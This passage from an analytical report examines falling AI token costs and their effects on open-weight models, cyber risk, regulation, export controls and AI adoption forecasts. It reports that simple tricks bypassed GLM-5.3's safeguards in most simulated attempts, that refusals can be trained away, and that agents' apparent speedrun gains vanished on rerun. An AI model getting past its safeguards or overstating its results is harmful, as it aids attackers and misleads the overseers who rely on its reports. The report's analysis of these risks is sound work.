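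A short lag in time can still mean a large gap in ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint UK and US test, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI warned that its July result could not predict whether open models would follow. Open models later did follow, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which found Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, comparable to an Anthropic model from June, a lag of about five months.

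### What it costs to run an open-weight model

AISI also compared costs, at the developers' advertised prices in July. The table covers tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed | Closed ÷ open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
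| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 | 45 |

A buyer who waited five months could save between half and nearly all of the price, depending on the model. The cheapest model was the weakest on long jobs. A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with either Claude model, but V4-Pro did not get as far as an older, mid-range Claude. The newest open models offer smaller savings. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best one cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed model.

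Running a leading model on one's own hardware costs far more. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes, more than five 288-gigabyte GPUs can hold, so the practical minimum is an eight-GPU server. At SemiAnalysis' rate of $2.26 an hour for each B300, that server costs about $18 an hour, or $158,000 a year, and a renter would pay more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the newer model in the same size class.

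Someone who needs the server for an afternoon can afford it. Running it all year for one person's questions would be very wasteful, because a nearly idle chip produces tokens at many times the cost of a busy one. Most users therefore do better with a hosting company that pools many customers, but the host can refuse requests or close accounts. People can avoid that control sooner with smaller models, which they can run on their own hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. That may not hold for long agent tasks, which very small models handle badly.

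### Dangerous capabilities get cheaper too

Pilz and colleagues predicted in 2023 that dangerous capabilities would appear first in the models of the best-funded developers and then spread, giving those developers time to build defences. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building such attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but Epoch AI's results are consistent with theirs.

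*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on the days or weeks between a developer publishing a security fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used published fixes for the Firefox browser to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. If a victim visited a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. The model failed to do the same to Google Chrome.

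The worked example above also applies to an attack that costs $1,000. If its cost fell threefold a year, it would reach $10 in about four years, and a criminal could then afford to attack targets that are not worth $1,000. The defender's costs fall at the same rate. Browser makers can search their own code with the same models and ship fixes faster, which would make each remaining flaw harder to find. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says these risks began to materialize with a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, though he also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the defence is working.

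Cheap tokens favour the side that can buy more of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could keep an advantage in defence by running more copies of a model, even after others have an equally good one. That advantage matters less in biology, where a defender with a better model may still have no quick cure for a harmful agent that a weaker model helped to design. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology or hacking tasks.

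Developers can make a model less dangerous before they publish its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtering removed much less ability than the model had gained in one generation. After publication, developers cannot withdraw the weights, and users can train away a model's refusals.

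### Rules based on training compute

Regulators need a way to decide which models to scrutinize, and training compute is easy to measure before anyone runs the model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Pilz and colleagues name GPT-4 as the first model above that level. They argue that overseeing the largest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

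A fixed threshold covers less over time because developers need fewer operations to reach a given performance. In image recognition, that number halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If language models improved at that pace, matching a model that needed 10^25 operations would take a sixteenth as many three years later, well below the threshold. Some specialized models were never near it. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 operations, and biological design tools of that kind might help someone make a weapon.

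Users can also buy capability after training, by letting a model reason longer or try a problem many times, and a threshold on training compute does not count that spending. If the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as *The Price of Progress* estimates, someone who spends ten times as much today gets a result that the smaller budget will buy only 12 to 17 months later. Spending a thousand times as much gives a lead of about 3 to 4.3 years. The loophole is therefore large for tasks where extra spending keeps improving the results.

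Governments could instead monitor large-scale use, as Pilz and colleagues also propose, because serving millions of people takes data centres that are hard to hide. This monitoring would miss a single $1,000 attack. Governments could also test what each model can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. These tests would cover small and efficient models too, but they have to happen before the weights are public.

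### Export controls and who owns the efficient chips

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since then has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Companies can rent chips abroad, so these shares are an imperfect measure of who uses the computing power.

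Despite that sevenfold difference, Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models, and by Raschka's measure the leading one is only three months behind. The controls seem to have limited how much AI China can run more than how good its models are. A strong model needs a large block of computing once, for training, but serving a whole economy takes computing every day.

How much export controls raise the cost of each token depends on the model. Suppose a country could buy nothing newer than the H100. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, DeepSeek R1 cost 15 times as much on that chip as on a GB300 rack at 40 tokens a second. If algorithms cut costs threefold a year, the country would need about two and a half years to reach today's cost on the rack. Llama 3.3 70B cost 2.4 times as much on the H100 as on the newer B200, so the country would need about ten months to reach today's cost on the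 B200.

Export controls remain effective as long as most of the savings come from hardware that only a few companies can make, such as fast memory and the links between chips in a rack. They become less effective if Chinese manufacturers learn to build comparable racks, or if most of the savings come from better algorithms, which spread with every open-weight release.

### Why access may stay concentrated

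The cheapest tokens come from equipment that few buyers can afford. A Rubin rack costs several million dollars and pays off only if many users keep it steadily busy. Supply is also limited. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that quarterly additions of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. When demand grows faster than that, as it did when GPU rents rose in 2026, the chips go to whoever pays most.

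Custom chips give their owners a further advantage. Pilz and colleagues expected companies such as Google to have lower costs and earlier access to their own designs than outside customers, and the figures for the TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño fit this expectation. But the advantage is modest. Blackwell's tokens cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as Jalapeño's, a gap equivalent to two to four months of progress if costs fall threefold a year.

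Gartner expects total spending on inference to rise because token use will grow faster than token costs fall. It warns companies not to confuse "the deflation of commodity tokens with the democratization of frontier reasoning", and advises them to send routine work to small models and reserve the most capable ones for high-margin tasks.

The strength of that case depends on whether the cost that falls is for a model of fixed size or for a fixed capability. Gartner's rate of 37 percent a year applies to a model of fixed size. At that rate, an agent that uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a chatbot would take 3.5 to 7.4 years to become as cheap as the chatbot is today. If the price of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, it would take only one to two years. Gartner's argument is therefore much stronger for people who always want the largest model than for people who want a particular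 job done. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes the same division, in which open models make a task far cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

High costs at the frontier also affect independent testing of AI models. *The Price of Progress* reports that running SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars for some models, and that one long-document test cost $5,000 to run on GPT-4. University groups often can't pay that for every new model. Much of the testing has moved to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of their data.

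## What cheaper tokens imply for diffusion forecasts

Forecasts of AI diffusion try to predict when firms will give work to AI agents. A firm that can afford an agent may still not use one. Some forecasts assume that a firm automates a task once AI does it for less than the worker. Others use a demand curve, which gives the number of tokens buyers want at each price. Forecasts of automated AI research often estimate how many agents the available chips can run instead.

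### When an agent costs less than a worker

Suppose a task takes an employee two hours and costs the firm $100. An agent tries it first, someone checks the result, and the employee does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. The firm saves money when

token cost + checking cost < success rate × cost of the worker

If the agent succeeds 75 percent of the time and checking costs $25, the firm can pay up to 0.75 × 100 − 25 = $50 for tokens. If the agent's session costs $200 today, the table shows how long the firm has to wait for that cost to fall to $50 under three price trends. All numbers in this example are invented.

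| Success rate | Checking cost | Most the firm can pay for tokens | Years if prices fall 5-fold a year | Years if prices halve every 1.10 years | Years if prices halve every 3.59 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $100 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 75% | $25 | $50 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | $25 | $25 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 50% | $40 | $10 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| 25% | $25 | $0 | never | never | never |

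In the second row, the time until automation ranges from under one year to more than seven, depending on the price trend. The fivefold rate, the low estimate for a fixed capability, applies to a firm willing to switch models. The other two rates are Du's half-lives for cheap models and flagships. The flagship rate is a very loose fit, but it indicates the price trend a firm might face if its task always needs the best model.

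A forecaster who ignores failures and checking would use the top row and expect automation in half the time the second row gives. In the bottom row, even free tokens would not make automation worthwhile, because checking costs as much as the agent's successes save.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it misses one failure in ten and each miss costs $1,000 to repair, the $50 in the second row drops to $27.50. Careful checking can also be slow. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes how Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor, had an agent update a paper he had published five years earlier. The agent gathered new data, ran the analysis and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the work by hand, and the student found several errors, including missing data.

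Better reliability can bring adoption forward as much as lower prices can. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. At the $150 hourly wage that METR (2026) assumes for AI research, a three-hour task costs $450 in labor, and half an hour of checking would cost $75. The most a firm could pay for tokens and still break even therefore rose from about $29 to $132 per task in seven months. If token prices fell fivefold a year, they would take about eleven months to have the same effect.

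### How demand responds to price

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If it stays constant, then

change in spending = (change in price)^(1 − elasticity)

The next table applies this to a fivefold price cut.

| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 0.45× |
| 1.0 | 5× | 1× |
| 1.1 | 5.9× | 1.2× |
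| 1.5 | 11× | 2.2× |
| 2.5 | 56× | 11× |

Total spending rises as prices fall only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Commentators call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenRouter, where several companies often host the same model at different prices. They compared day-to-day changes in those prices with changes in each host's traffic and found an elasticity just above 1. That figure includes customers who moved from one host to another. If a host cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 percent more traffic, but half of the gain comes from rival hosts, only the other half is new demand. Demirer and colleagues therefore think a Jevons effect is unlikely in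 the short run.

OpenRouter can also send requests to the cheapest host automatically, which would raise the measured elasticity without any customer deciding to use more. But day-to-day prices can't capture the slower response, in which developers build products that would have been too expensive before, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher.

Market totals look more like a Jevons effect. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token use grew 450 percent. Spending would then have risen 2.75-fold, and if price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about 2.5. If the true elasticity is 1.1, the price cut explains only a 2.1-fold increase in tokens, and other causes account for a further factor of 2.6. Bain's analysts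 point to firms upgrading to better models and to agents that use more tokens per request.

The OpenRouter data support that explanation. In 2025 the average price paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from $2 to $4 for output, although the price of GPT-4-level models had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Buyers moved to better models. On a capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January and 0.44 in December. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score, but their share of tokens fell from 45 percent in August to 25 percent in December. When use grows at a constant average price, forecasters can't estimate price elasticity from that growth.

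Rogelberg also reports that spending on language models doubled in about half a year, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data. But *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics*, by the trading firm Citadel Securities, describes a Silicon Data expenditure index as a measure of the price and mix of tokens. If this is the same index, the doubling may mean that buyers moved to more expensive models, which is weak evidence about total spending.

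Shortages also make demand harder to measure. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying in mid-2026 that they could not meet demand. While chips are sold out, token volumes reflect how much the industry can supply, and buyers might want far more at the same price.

A cautious forecast would assume a short-run price elasticity of about 1, so that price cuts alone leave spending roughly unchanged, and add a separate growth term for better models and new uses. That growth has had the larger effect so far, and forecasters can't predict it from chip data.

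### What heavy users spend

OpenAI researchers' use of agents shows how large that second term can get. The company values that use at the list prices customers pay.

| Date in 2026 | Median researcher's AI use per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | Tunguz |
| Mid-August | over $600 | OpenAI |
| Autumn | $2,400 | OpenAI |

Tunguz calculates that the first step alone was a 40-fold increase in under five months. No list price fell by nearly that much, and a price cut would in any case have lowered the dollar value of the same number of tokens. Willison guesses that a better model caused a jump in late July. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the growth continued into the autumn.

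At METR's $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200, so the median researcher uses AI worth twice that wage. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own tokens, and its researchers probably earn more than $150 an hour, so the true ratio is lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users use $23,000 worth of AI a day.

Few other companies spend on this scale. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its yearly AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. That is about $70 per working day, less than a thirtieth of the OpenAI figure. For employees who reach the cap, the elasticity is 1, since halving the price would let them buy twice as many tokens. Cheaper tokens would raise use at Uber immediately, while OpenAI's use grew mostly for other reasons.

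Even inside OpenAI, where every department has access to the same tools, use grew at very different rates. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user's output tokens grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department from November 2025 to June 2026. Price can't explain those differences. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but that adoption outside the company was lower and more uneven. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that all the figures come from the company.

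Consumer use has also grown without price cuts that users would notice. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, ChatGPT grew from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million in August. Most users paid nothing in either month. Cheaper inference helped by making it affordable for OpenAI to offer the free service to more people.

### Limits that cheaper tokens leave in place

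Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also mention bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

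In the threshold formula, token cost is the obstacle to a use when the agent's successes are worth more than the cost of checking its work, but not enough to cover the tokens as well. If checking alone costs more than the successes are worth, the obstacle is reliability. Laws and professional rules can block a use however cheap tokens become.

| Use | Main limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding with agents | Cost | Uber's cap on spending |
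| Code that runs AI models, at OpenAI | Reliability | Agents fail 75% of the harder tasks |
| Open-ended AI research | Reliability | Expert reviewers rejected agents' papers |
| New medicines | Law and the length of trials | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Legal advice | Law | Kapoor and colleagues |

Firms also have to pay for integration, and cheaper tokens don't lower that cost. Suppose a firm has to spend $200,000 on connecting an agent to its systems and retraining staff. This adds $10 per task if the firm runs 20,000 tasks, but $200 per task if it runs 1,000, which is more than the whole task costs in the earlier example. Large firms can therefore adopt a tool years before small ones that pay the same price per token. In *KI ist anders*, asator quotes the published version of Demirer and colleagues' study, which makes the similar point that AI's economic impact will depend on how quickly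 firms adapt their internal processes.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI adoption lags decades behind innovation in safety-critical uses. One of their examples is a tool that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Such predictions take little computing, so cheaper chips would not speed the tool's adoption.

These limits change how much a cost forecast matters, because a firm adopts AI for a task only when the last obstacle is removed. If tokens will be cheap enough in 2.2 years but the firm needs five years to reorganize, it will adopt in five years. It will still adopt in five years if prices fall faster and tokens are cheap enough in 0.9 years. The faster price decline has no effect unless the reorganization also speeds up.

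The argument is weakest for work that needs no permission and little reorganization, such as programming, where agents spread within months. Rising token use doesn't show whether the argument is right, because a firm may buy many tokens long before it changes how it works. Kapoor and colleagues don't put dates on their claim, so it is hard to test against a forecast that does.

### Inference cost in forecasts of automated AI research

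Some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development, and their forecasts depend on how many agents a company can run:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

Cost affects the diffusion forecast only through the number of tokens each chip produces. If the chip seller cuts its margin, a company can buy more chips, but the chips it already owns can't run more agents.

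*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group the AI Futures Project, includes the cost of running a model in its central milestone, the "superhuman coder." A company reaches it when 5 percent of its computing power can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A model that is skilled enough does not qualify if running that many agents takes more computing power than this.

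Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 engineers and a million chips, of which 50,000 are set aside for agents. If each agent needs the output of 17 chips, the company can run about 3,000 agents, a tenth of the 30,000 the milestone requires. The table shows how soon it would close that gap at the growth rates found earlier for computing and inference capacity, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of 1.9 a year.

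| What improves | Yearly growth in agents | Years to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | 2.6× | 2.4 |
| Computing power and tokens per unit of it | 4.6× | 1.5 |
| The same, with better algorithms | 8.7× | 1.1 |

In this example, leaving out inference efficiency would delay the forecast milestone by more than a year. A company that already had enough chips when its model became skilled enough would see no delay.

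The speed requirement may matter more than the number of agents. In the earlier SemiAnalysis example, serving each user about ten times as fast cut a GPU's output nearly 30-fold. At 4.6-fold growth a year, a company would need 2.2 years to make up that loss. Because the definition concerns how long tasks take, the company could avoid some of the loss by splitting a task among several slower agents, but not every task splits well.

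Once the milestone is reached, cheaper inference has a much smaller effect. Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed supply about 900 times as much coding labour, but the AI Futures Project estimated that they would make AI research only about five times as fast. A power law fitted to those two numbers implies that ten times as many agents would make research 1.7 times as fast. The extra agents would spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments, or for someone to decide which experiments to run.

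METR's measurements give an idea of what those experiments cost. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which it and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The researchers tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They estimated that each 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 of human labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort involved.

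In July 2026 METR estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000. The apparent progress made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the models' final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but a contest maintainer would have accepted only about 70 percent of their changes.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by 10 to 30 percent. METR thinks a better set-up would have wasted less on experiments. It also thinks that even much lower costs would not have changed the horizons dramatically, because the agents stopped finding improvements long before they ran out of money.

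OpenAI's researchers, who work on larger problems with better models, also report limits other than token cost. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a tighter limit as agents remove other bottlenecks. Agents and experiments run on the same kinds of chips, so more efficient inference would help indirectly by freeing chips for experiments.
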